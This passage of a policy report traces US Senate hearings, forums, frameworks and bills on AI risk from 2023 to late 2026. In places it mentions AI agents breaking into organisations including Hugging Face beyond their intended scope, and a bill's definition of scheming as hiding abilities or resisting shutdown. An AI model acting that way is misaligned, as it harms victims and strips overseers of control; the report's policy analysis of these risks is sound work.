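Ng did ask for government funding so that NIST, the Department of Energy and other agencies could work out realistic risk scenarios and estimate their probability. He also wanted a law giving researchers and journalists access to information from the largest platforms.

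Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, treated "AI doomerism" as a threat in itself. Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that people were predicting the end of humanity with little or no data, and that rules based on their fears would entrench large companies and help China catch up. He most wanted to protect open-source AI. His best argument was that universities cannot afford to train large models, so they need access to models trained by others.

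He also claimed that recent advances had "solved" the black-box problem, meaning that people could now explain how AI models reached their conclusions, but he did not cite any of these advances. Kaplan, whose company was working on this, wrote for the same forum that it was "a very difficult problem", though he was optimistic about solving it. Publishing a model lets more people study it, but reviewers cannot read its numbers line by line as they can ordinary program code.

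In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023) repeated her complaint about talk of "God-like AI". Schumer had used a similar phrase, "digital god", in his opening remarks. She recalled similar fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she thought stopping the research would have been wrong.

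Physicists had strong evidence that the collider was safe, since cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI more intelligent than people. The fear of the collider was unfounded, but that is little help in judging whether the fear of AI is too.

Omaar was less dismissive of the danger than Ng or Casado. She accepted that policymakers could not know which experts were right, and proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it and plan how to alert the world if somebody built it. Companies would take part voluntarily. The plan would help if people had time to respond after the alarm, but Bourgon expected them to lose control soon after such AI became possible.

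### Putting present harms first

In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), Haven, who directed the research institute Data & Society, argued that dealing with current risks was the best way to prepare for future ones. The current risks she listed were racial bias in medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, civil rights abuses in policing and damage to people's jobs. She thought Congress should build rules and institutions to address these, then use the same ones for new dangers.

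She objected to making doomsday scenarios the main focus because she considered them "unprovable and unfalsifiable", but she did not tell senators to ignore them. She contrasted them with nuclear weapons, whose effects the world had seen before governments agreed to limit them. That is a fair point about evidence, but governments that wait for equally clear proof about AI might not get it until a catastrophe has happened.

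Some of these claims were also easier to test than Haven suggested. She praised researchers for testing whether AI could help create new poisons and bioweapons, but she classed a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure as a thought experiment. By September 2026, AI agents had broken into several organisations without permission, though none of the known targets was a power grid or anything similar.

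Haven asked for mandatory testing before release, public reporting, and a right to refuse AI that proved unsafe or violated civil rights. The first two overlap with what Amodei and Bourgon wanted. She disagreed with them about alignment, which she thought was too narrow a goal. A system can do exactly what its developer intends and still serve a harmful purpose, so she wanted the public to have a say in what AI is for. Bengio shared part of this concern because he thought a small group could still use controllable AI to seize power.

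Renée Cummings, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, also concentrated on systems already in use. In *A Trauma-Informed Approach to Auditing Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2023), she wrote about how to audit software that helps organisations make decisions about people.

Okezue Bell represented Fidutam, a campaign group with more than 1,500 members. Fidutam's *AI Insight Forum Statement* says that AGI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that discrimination, disinformation and the exploitation of low-paid data workers could also threaten democracy. It criticises effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, for drawing money and attention towards distant risks. But it calls the conflict over which risks to prioritise a "false choice", because Congress can work on both kinds. Bell told Miller that whether AGI should be the main concern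 was among the forum's most contentious questions.

He was right that Congress could do both, and the two sides had more in common than their dispute suggests. But rules for present harms would not automatically prevent loss of control. A bias audit can examine how a product treats people, but Bengio wanted to stop some systems before developers had finished training them. Schumer's programme also gives little support to the fear that doomsday scenarios would displace every other topic, since it gave them two hours across nine forums.

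### Does a sceptic need a solution to the control problem?

Russell told Miller that people were entitled to be sceptical "if you already know how to solve that problem", meaning how to keep control of AI more powerful than people. He said that nobody at the forum claimed to know how, but many said there was no risk.

Taken literally, his standard is too strict. The disaster he fears can happen only if developers build such AI, nobody knows how to control it by then, and it does enormous damage. Solving the control problem would remove the danger, but a sceptic can also doubt one of the other conditions without having a theory of alignment. Omaar left open whether anyone would ever build AGI, and Ng thought it would be very hard for even a rogue system to kill everyone.

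Russell's point works better against a p(doom) of exactly zero, which implies certainty, than against a low one. People who think AGI is possible but can't say how to control it may reasonably give a low probability, but not zero. That applies especially to anyone investing in the hope that AGI will arrive. Some who answered zero may have meant "negligible", since Schumer had allowed only 30 seconds.

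The remark can also be read as a claim about who bears the burden of proof. Russell still wanted developers to prove their systems safe, as he had in July. Ng objected that nobody can prove a negative. He said he could not prove that AI wouldn't kill everyone, just as he could not prove that radio signals from Earth wouldn't attract hostile aliens. But a regulator can ask a company for evidence about one system rather than proof about AI in general. Bengio asked only that the system be "sufficiently safe". Russell, by contrast, wrote of ensuring safety "with absolute certainty", a standard that might keep useful systems off the market indefinitely.

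Choosing between these standards requires some idea of the probability, though Russell disliked giving one. With about eight billion people alive, Ng's figure of 1 in 10 million implies about 800 expected deaths over a century, too few to justify delaying a major new medicine. A 10 per cent risk, the lowest that fits Bourgon's answer, implies 800 million. Nobody at the forum had evidence that could settle the disagreement. That uncertainty is a good reason to pay for better tests and measurements, which Ng, Titus, Haven and Bourgon all supported in some form. It is harder to say whether the uncertainty also justifies the licences and prohibitions Bourgon wanted.

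### What Schumer concluded

Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, listed four points on which he thought everyone could agree:

- AI could bring great benefits, but posed both immediate and long-term risks if left unchecked.
- Competition among open-source developers could improve safety, but only if the leading companies took a more open approach.
- The government had to create and enforce guardrails, so that unscrupulous companies did not start a race to the bottom.
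- Research on alignment was key to reducing existential risk, and the federal government should help it happen quickly and in the United States.

The point about open source was much closer to Casado's position than to Bengio's or Russell's. Both scientists had written that publishing powerful models made catastrophe more likely, so it is unlikely that everyone agreed. Schumer nevertheless repeated the point to reporters afterwards. *Schumer stresses role of open-source AI development to avoid ‘doomsday’ scenarios* (Weber, 2023) quotes him as saying that open source had been "a big part of every discussion we've had".

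His support for alignment research was a gain for people worried about loss of control, but he did not mention licences, an off-switch, a duty to prove safety or an international coalition. "Guardrails" could have included any or none of these.

Schumer told reporters that the panelists had taken a calmer approach than many of the experts who warned about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. One reason is that such experts were a minority on his guest list. Bourgon's written statement was an exception, calling extinction the most likely result of the course developers were on. Young told the same reporters that dividing risks into "doomsday level" and everything else would be too simple, and that the senators needed a way to measure the many levels in between.

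The hosts said legislation would follow soon. Rounds told reporters that the group was considering "five or six" bills, but he would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). He said it was now time for the committees "to actually step in".

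## The bills of the senators who ran the hearings

Blumenthal and Hawley introduced their first bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, in June 2023, before they heard from Amodei, Bengio and Russell. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It was unclear whether it also protected a company whose chatbot wrote something harmful, and the senators wanted to make sure it did not.

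Blumenthal told the July hearing that he and Hawley had acted on advice from witnesses at two earlier hearings, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Hawley said the bill would protect Americans' right to defend their privacy and safety in court against any company that developed or deployed AI. That overstated the bill's effect, because it would have removed only one defence, and an injured person would still have needed to show that the company had broken some other law.

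In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and the bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

### The framework of September 2023

On 8 September 2023, 45 days after the July hearing, the two senators published a plan for a much broader law. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) quotes Blumenthal calling it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections that the government could enforce. He hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year.

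Senator Blumenthal's office published the framework, a single page with five headings. Under the first, licensing, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting accidents. The body could audit applicants and would report on AI's economic effects, including on jobs. The senators, both former state attorneys general, wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to limit regulatory capture, and suggested that state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers.

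The senators went further than Altman by naming GPT-4. He had told Hirono in May that the models of 2023 did not need licences. But the senators' conditions concerned a company's procedures, and they did not specify whether the oversight body could refuse a licence if a model failed its tests, the power Amodei had most wanted the government to have.

The other four headings covered:

- **Liability.** The oversight body and injured people could both take AI companies to court over breaches of privacy, civil rights violations and other harms. Congress would clarify that Section 230 did not apply to AI. It would also ban sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, AI-generated child abuse material and election interference.
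- **National security.** Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that grossly violated human rights.
- **Transparency.** Developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy, limits and safety, and give independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate it. Users would have a right to know they were dealing with AI. Companies would have to watermark deepfakes or label them in some other technical way, and a public database would record serious accidents.
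- **Consumers and children.** People would have a right to know when AI had made an important decision about them and to have a person review it. They would control the use of their personal data, and strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

The framework did not mention extinction, biological weapons or loss of control. It called for "safety brakes", but its examples were notices to consumers and human review of decisions, not a way to shut down a system. Blumenthal had said in July that the new agency should invest in countermeasures against out-of-control AI, but the framework left that out too.

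### How the witnesses of 12 September received it

Four days later the subcommittee asked three new witnesses what they thought of the plan. Blumenthal told them that "there will be regulation" and that the "only question is how soon and what," according to the Tech Policy Press transcript.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, was the most enthusiastic, calling the framework "a very strong and positive step in the right direction." He considered licences indispensable for frontier models and the riskiest uses. But he did not think one agency could do everything. The Food and Drug Administration would still have to approve medicines, so it would need its own AI experts. He also wanted any AI that controlled a power grid or water supply to have a safety brake, similar to the circuit breaker in a house.

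Ossoff pointed out that a law has to define what it covers, and asked whether a company would need the licence to train a model, to sell it or to use it. Smith answered that it should mostly be a licence to deploy. He compared it to aviation, where Boeing must have a new aircraft certified before United Airlines can fly it. He said developers might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended. Bengio had wanted licensing to start earlier, from development onwards.

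Smith also described a model that a licensing rule based on size would not cover. An academic might build a small open-source model that could do only four things well, one of which was helping to create a new virus. Microsoft was trying to build safety systems into its data centres so that open-source models could run there without causing such harm. That would suit Microsoft, which rents out computing power, but it would not restrain someone who ran the model elsewhere.

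Nvidia's William Dally accepted stricter licensing for high-risk uses but opposed trying to control who could create models. He said that even a very large model would fit on a USB drive, and that people who couldn't train one in the United States would do it abroad. He also rejected Amodei's case for export limits on chips, saying "there really isn't a choke point". He argued that if foreign customers couldn't buy American chips, they would buy others, programmers would write software for those instead, and the United States would lose its lead.

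Nvidia had an obvious reason to oppose limits on its exports. The later success of Chinese open-weight models partly supports his argument, but it doesn't show how much further their developers would have got with unrestricted access to American chips.

When Dally dismissed uncontrollable AI as science fiction, Blumenthal answered that "science fiction has a way of coming true". Dally said that an AI's output can do no harm unless somebody connects it to something harmful, and that for any critical task a person should stand between the output and what it is connected to. The advice is sensible but assumes that developers can control what a system is connected to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

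Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned the senators against "half measures" such as audits, transparency and ethical principles. He considered these necessary but insufficient, and said they leave people with the impression that the government has done enough. Companies could turn audits into box-checking while continuing to profit from surveillance. He praised the framework for combining several tools, but wanted Congress to go further by making companies liable for defective design, imposing duties of loyalty and care on them, and banning some uses, such as emotion recognition and predictive policing.

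Hartzog's rule was that if a company can't make a system safe, "it shouldn't exist". Russell had taken nearly the same position in July, but out of different fears. Hartzog was thinking of discrimination and surveillance.

Hawley spent much of his time on children and pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's chatbot, which both men believed was 13. He cited the Sydney conversation, which Russell had described in July to make a different point, as a reason to keep chatbots away from 13-year-olds. Smith replied that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system and that Microsoft had fixed the problem by the next day.

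Kennedy doubted that the Senate could do what Blumenthal hoped. He thought senators were not nearly ready to write "a bill that looks like somebody designed it on purpose", and expected them to move in small steps. He was right about the timetable, since the year ended without the detailed proposal. The framework never became a single comprehensive bill.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

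The pair introduced their next AI bill in July 2025, when Republicans controlled the Senate, with Hawley as lead sponsor. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would stop companies from training models on people's copyrighted work without permission, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026). Hawley had raised a similar issue about personal data with the July 2023 witnesses.

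They introduced their bill on dangerous AI on 29 September 2025, more than two years after the July hearing. FedScoop noted that President Trump was then moving away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies such a system would have to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, which already oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. The developer would have to hand over the system's code, training data and trained parameters on request.

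No one could release a system without complying, even as an open-weight model. The penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its testers would run classified tests, with teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers trying to get past a model's safeguards. They would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident", a term that covers six things:

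- loss of control
- the risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist group or other adversary of the government turns the system into a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets
- "scheming behavior", meaning that a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its abilities or trying to prevent a shutdown
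- an attempt at any of these

The bill defines loss of control much more broadly than the July witnesses did. Any one of seven kinds of behaviour is enough, including subverting a shutdown mechanism and behaving "contrary to its instruction". Taken literally, the latter includes a chatbot writing 120 words when someone asked for 100. Only the last of the seven mentions harm to humanity. Nearly every model would meet the definition sometimes, so the department would have to grade incidents by severity for its estimates to be useful. The broad definition does have the advantage of clearly covering the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents went beyond their intended scope.

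Biological weapons, Amodei's main concern, do not appear by name. A terrorist group that used AI to make one would count, but it is less clear that a lone novice would.

The bill's most important limit is that a developer must take part in the tests but does not have to pass them. The department would give the company a report on the risks it found, and the company could then release the model. Some coverage missed this. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described fines for operating "without government clearance", and Reason wrote that the department could nationalise a technology it judged too dangerous. The bill does not give the department that power. It lists nationalisation as one possibility among the options the department would draw up for Congress in case superintelligence seems likely.

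The bill left licensing, the first item in the 2023 framework, for later consideration. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including standards, licensing requirements and perhaps a new agency. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The sponsors said it would give Congress evidence on which to base regulation. This partly answers the objection that nobody knew how to test frontier models well enough to license them, but companies could still release dangerous models in the meantime.

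The threshold would also become outdated. Amodei told the subcommittee in 2023 that training methods were doubling in efficiency every year. If that continues, by the end of the seven years a developer could match a model at the threshold with less than 1 per cent of the computation. The department could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

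### The push for a vote in 2026

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed that referral as the latest action.

The sponsors used the attack on Hugging Face as a new argument for their bill. In early September, Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, September 2026). He and Blumenthal also wrote to the leaders of Congress to ask for a vote on the bill. They wrote that the recent attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

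The senators' bills did not get a vote before the election. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before its recess, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that wider Senate talks between the parties on AI safety had stalled by 29 September.

On 16 September 2026, Kennedy, who had expected baby steps in 2023, sought unanimous consent to advance a bill requiring a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the United States. The developer, not the government, would decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the rule was so open-ended that it might apply to search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence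 risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy rejected this proposal because another study could mean more delay.

At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley returned to liability and announced a bill that would make companies liable for harm from AI agents they had designed recklessly, and users liable for deploying agents recklessly. The bill would also let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and had not created reasonable safeguards. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that it was unclear when he would introduce the bill.

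Hawley also rejected an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies work together. Earlier that month, Amodei had called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and rivals who agree to slow down may need such an exemption. Hawley saw such coordination as collusion between companies he had wanted to restrain since 2023.

Both senators kept working on children's use of AI. Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, had 12 co-sponsors, including Blumenthal. In April, *Reason* considered it the most likely of the current AI bills to become law, but objected that the age checks could link people's conversations to their identities. On 21 October the two senators sent Google nine questions about AI in schools (Keith, 2026, *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*).

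Democrats then won both chambers in November. Their Senate majority will be 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will still need at least four Republican votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes. If the Risk Evaluation Act does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

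The table compares the July 2023 requests with the framework and the 2025 bill. A dash in the last column means neither document led to a later step on the request.

| July request | 2023 framework | 2025 bill | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure supply chain for chips and models (Amodei) | Export controls and sanctions | No | Some chip controls in force; Congress considering stricter ones |
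| Mandatory safety tests (Amodei) | Testing programme needed for a licence | Government tests, but no need to pass | No vote on the bill |
| Money for measurement and testing research (Amodei) | No | Testing programme, but no sum of money | No vote on the bill |
| Licences and independent audits (Bengio) | Yes, with audits by the oversight body | Licensing a subject for later advice; outside assessments where feasible | No vote on the bill |
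| Legal liability (Bengio) | Yes | No | Section 230 bill expired; Hawley announced a bill on AI agents |
| Safety research on the scale of capability research (Bengio) | No | No | – |
| Multilateral laboratories for countermeasures (Bengio) | No | No | – |
| Limits on releasing large pretrained models (Bengio) | Only on transfers to certain countries | Developer must join the programme first | No vote on the bill |
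| National agency (Russell) | Independent oversight body | Programme in an existing department | No vote on the bill |
| Right to know one is dealing with a machine (Russell) | Yes | No | – |
| No algorithm that can decide to kill (Russell) | No | No | – |
| Kill switch (Russell) | No | Tests for resistance to shutdown, but no switch | Paul blocked Kennedy's separate bill |
| Forced recall (Russell) | No | No | – |
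| Computers that run only code proved safe (Russell) | No | No | – |

### What the July testimony may have caused

Most of the ideas in the framework predated the July witnesses' testimony, although it appeared soon after that hearing. Altman and Marcus had both asked for a licensing agency in May, and Hawley's principles in June included licensing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that its executive director also told a House committee in June about the possibility of an agency to license AI software.

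Blumenthal's opening remarks in July already contained much of the framework. Saying that he was "building on our previous hearing", he listed licensing, outside testing and audits, limits on AI in elections, watermarks, and data access for researchers. The list is imperfect evidence that he had made up his mind, because he had already read the three written statements and praised their suggestions. Hawley's June principles are better evidence, since he published them before anyone had written those statements.

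The July witnesses introduced the subcommittee to the ideas of multilateral laboratories, domestic limits on publishing large models, a kill switch and computers that check proofs, but none of these reached the framework. Their testimony may have influenced two other clauses. Amodei's first request was for export controls, but the Biden administration had already restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, and Blumenthal cited those rules as a first step. All three witnesses supported mandatory accident reports, but only after Blumenthal had raised the subject.

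On 12 September Blumenthal said all three hearings were a means of getting legislation. He said he had to spread information to build a coalition, so that his colleagues would understand "what's at stake". By that account, he wanted the July witnesses mainly to help persuade other senators to support measures he already favoured. Only four other senators came to hear those witnesses, and no comprehensive bill followed.

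The 2025 bill is closer than the framework to what the witnesses had warned about, because it covers deception, self-replication and resistance to shutdown, which the framework did not. The July testimony may have contributed, but many other researchers had studied the same dangers in the two years between the testimony and the bill. The bill also counts damage to labour markets as an adverse incident, which reflects Hawley's long-standing concerns more than anything Amodei, Bengio or Russell asked for. It would have the government investigate whether AI threatens humanity's existence. In September 2026, a year after introducing the bill, Hawley said he did not know whether it does.

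## The Senate's 2024 AI roadmap and the law since

On 15 May 2024, five months after the last Insight Forum, Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young published their conclusions as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, was 31 pages long, about a third of it an appendix. In it, the four senators mostly asked Senate committees to consider or draft laws in their own fields. The roadmap was not a bill and imposed no duties.

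The senators' most specific request was that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence "as soon as possible", a target they took from an earlier federal commission on AI and national security. Schumer said that defence might receive a similar amount, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, a report from November 2026, spreads the $32 billion over three years, but the senators clearly meant an annual figure.

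Some of the money would have gone to what witnesses and forum guests had requested. Amodei had asked for funding for NIST's work on testing and the National AI Research Resource, and the senators supported both. They also wanted to fund the new AI Safety Institute, which Bourgon had wanted put in charge of mandatory tests.

### How firm the passage on risks was

The passage on AI risks takes up less than two pages. In it, the senators "encourage" companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". A company that ignored this advice would have broken no law, and companies usually have a large say in their own industry's standards. The senators then asked the committees to "consider a resilient risk regime", meaning rules that could change along with the technology, and added six requests. The committees should:

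- "support" better methods of testing and auditing AI
- "investigate" the effects of publishing models or keeping them closed
- "develop an analytical framework" for deciding when to require tests before release
- "explore whether there is a need" for a centre where companies and the government share information about AI risks
- "consider" rules based on what AI systems can do, covering short-, medium- and long-term risks
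- "develop legislation" to advance research on managing the risks

Only the last item asks for a bill, and that bill would promote research without restricting any developer. Amodei had wanted Congress to require tests before release, but the senators asked their colleagues to work out when such a requirement would be justified.

The senators preferred to decide which systems need rules by looking at their capabilities, as Altman had in May 2023. Bengio had suggested using the amount of computation as a rough guide, and Ng wanted to regulate only applications. If tests could not measure a capability directly, the senators would accept a substitute measure for the time being, which could well be computation.

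The senators addressed AGI under national security, asking the committees to define it, estimate how likely it was and how much danger it would pose, and then write a suitable policy. They also proposed working out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with secrets about nuclear weapons. That proposal suggests a much more serious view of what AI might become than the rest of the document does.

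The table compares requests from the doomsday forum with the closest passages in the roadmap.

| Request in December 2023 | Closest passage in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| Proof of safety before a developer fully trains a dangerous system (Bengio) | Decide when to require tests before release |
| An off-switch held by a regulator (Bengio) | None |
| A regulator decides whether a company may publish a powerful model (Bengio) | Investigate the effects of open and closed release |
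| Code in each open-weight copy that lets a regulator shut it down (Russell) | None |
| Mandatory tests, with results sent to the AI Safety Institute (Bourgon) | Money for the institute |
| A register of advanced chips (Bourgon) | Study whether security mechanisms on chips are feasible |
| A coalition of countries that prevents AI smarter than people (Bourgon) | Give agencies the authority to pursue international agreements on AI |
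| An institute to define AGI and test for it (Omaar) | Define AGI and assess its likelihood and risks |
| Money to estimate realistic risks (Ng) | Legislation to advance research on risks |
| Public reporting by companies (Haven) | Consider rules on transparency |

Omaar and Ng, who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, got more of what they wanted than Bengio, Russell or Bourgon, partly because they had asked for less. Senators can support research into a danger without deciding whether it is real, but those who think it is imaginary are hard to persuade that AI needs an off-switch or a licence.

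Schumer closed the eighth forum, on doomsday scenarios, by calling alignment research key to reducing existential risk, but the roadmap's main text does not name alignment research or mention extinction. The phrase "doomsday scenarios" appears once, in the introduction, and the senators renamed the eighth forum "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" in their list of forums.

### Criticism from both sides

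Technology companies were pleased with the roadmap, and IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, promised to help "bring this roadmap to life". Miller and Hendrix (2024) reported in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* that most civil society groups disliked it. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, found the word "bias" only three times in the roadmap, including twice in the appendix. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had attended the second forum, wondered whether the senators had used ChatGPT to write it.

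Maya Wiley, a civil rights leader who had attended the first forum, told Roll Call that the plan was almost entirely about investment that would help large technology companies. On 20 May, the privacy group EPIC and 52 other organisations and advocates published a "shadow report" (EPIC, 2024). They argued that a process that began with "industry in the driver's seat" was bound to fail the public (quoted in Axios, 2024).

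People worried about catastrophic risk complained instead that the roadmap had largely avoided the subject. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported that several lawmakers planned to press the issue for that reason. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that if a government waited for frontier models to do concrete harm, it would almost certainly regulate too late.

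The roadmap set no firm rules on either present harms or doomsday scenarios, and the two groups of critics shared some demands. The directors of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, called for rules requiring companies to show that their products were safe before releasing them. Bengio and Russell had asked for the same thing because they feared loss of control.

Schumer called the roadmap "balanced". He said the working group had always meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees, and he expected several of them to produce bills the Senate could pass by the end of the year, according to The Hill's *Advocates warn Schumer’s AI ‘roadmap’ doesn’t go far enough*. Rumman Chowdhury, another guest at the first forum, criticized the plan but was not surprised by it. She called it "a guidance document" for senators and thought the group could hardly have advanced a specific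 bill in a year when many senators faced election.

AI Now's directors were harsher, calling the forums a "stalling tactic". That implies Congress would otherwise have acted, which is doubtful. Blumenthal and Hawley were free to turn their licensing framework into a bill during the forums but did not manage to. However, Schumer largely controlled which bills reached a vote, so other senators had a reason to wait for his conclusions. Congress passed no law on frontier models that year.

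### The Romney group's framework and bill

Four other senators had already sent Schumer's group a firmer proposal in April 2024. Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King wrote a framework devoted entirely to extreme risks. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, describes a federal body that would oversee the hardware, development and release of the most advanced models. Developers would have to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks. The rules would apply only to models more advanced than any that existed at the time.

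All four dangers involve people misusing AI. MIRI, Bourgon's organisation, welcomed the framework but asked the senators to also cover loss of control. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even when the people using them meant well. The senators had addressed Amodei's main concern from July 2023, but not Bengio's or Russell's.

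Schumer's group did not adopt the idea of an oversight body. Romney told Roll Call in June that his plan was unlikely to pass that year because "we move as slow as molasses". He, his colleagues and the Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced it as a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, on 19 December. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) confirms the date.

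According to the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act”* (2024), the bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. The office would write a "take-home test" for developers to check their own models for extreme risks. It would then have 90 days to review a model's safeguards before release, with a presumption of approval. Developers would also have to meet cybersecurity standards, and owners of the most advanced data centres would have to report the centres' locations.

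The Romney group's bill was closer to Amodei's requests than anything else senators had put into a bill by then, though it still left out loss of control. It combined tests before release with protection against theft, and its presumption of approval implies that officials could sometimes refuse a model. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, officials could not refuse a model that did badly in its tests.

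Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, called the bill a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress". The bill expired about two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended. Romney, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate at the same time.

### Federal law in late 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any law requiring AI developers to address catastrophic risk. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement in Congress on what such a law should contain.

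The closest thing to a federal duty on AI companies was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. They did not have to stop if the results were bad. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which he could do without a new law from Congress because Congress had not written the requirements into statute.

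The AI Safety Institute tested models by agreement with their developers and could not block a release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). No law establishes CAISI, so a future administration could close it or change its purpose. House Republicans hoped to change that before Democrats took over in January 2027. Their bill would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

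The government had gone furthest towards meeting Amodei's first request, to keep advanced chips from adversaries, but it then relaxed some of the controls. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In November 2026 the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding stricter limits to the annual defence bill.

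The most recent federal step on safety was voluntary. In September 2026 Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Their companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, but no regulator can punish a company that ignores its auditors. In 2023 Bengio had asked for independent audits as a condition of a licence that a regulator could refuse. The witnesses at the July 2023 hearing had objected to that year's voluntary commitments because they, too, could not be enforced.

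Congress could still pass laws connected with AI. On 3 December 2026 Trump signed an act that speeds up permits for energy projects and requires new data centres to have plans to pay for the extra electricity they need or generate their own. The sponsors he thanked included Heinrich, one of the four forum hosts (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). Voters can see a higher electricity bill, and both parties wanted to be the one that prevented it, but politicians feel less pressure over a catastrophe that has not happened.

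### State laws on frontier AI

States acted first. California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. The largest of them must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. All of these developers must report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

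New York's RAISE Act also requires safety plans and incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

The California law is much closer to the transparency standard Amodei proposed in 2025 than to the compulsory tests and licences the July witnesses asked for. It does cover loss of control, which the Romney group left out, and its reporting rule meets a request that all three July witnesses supported.

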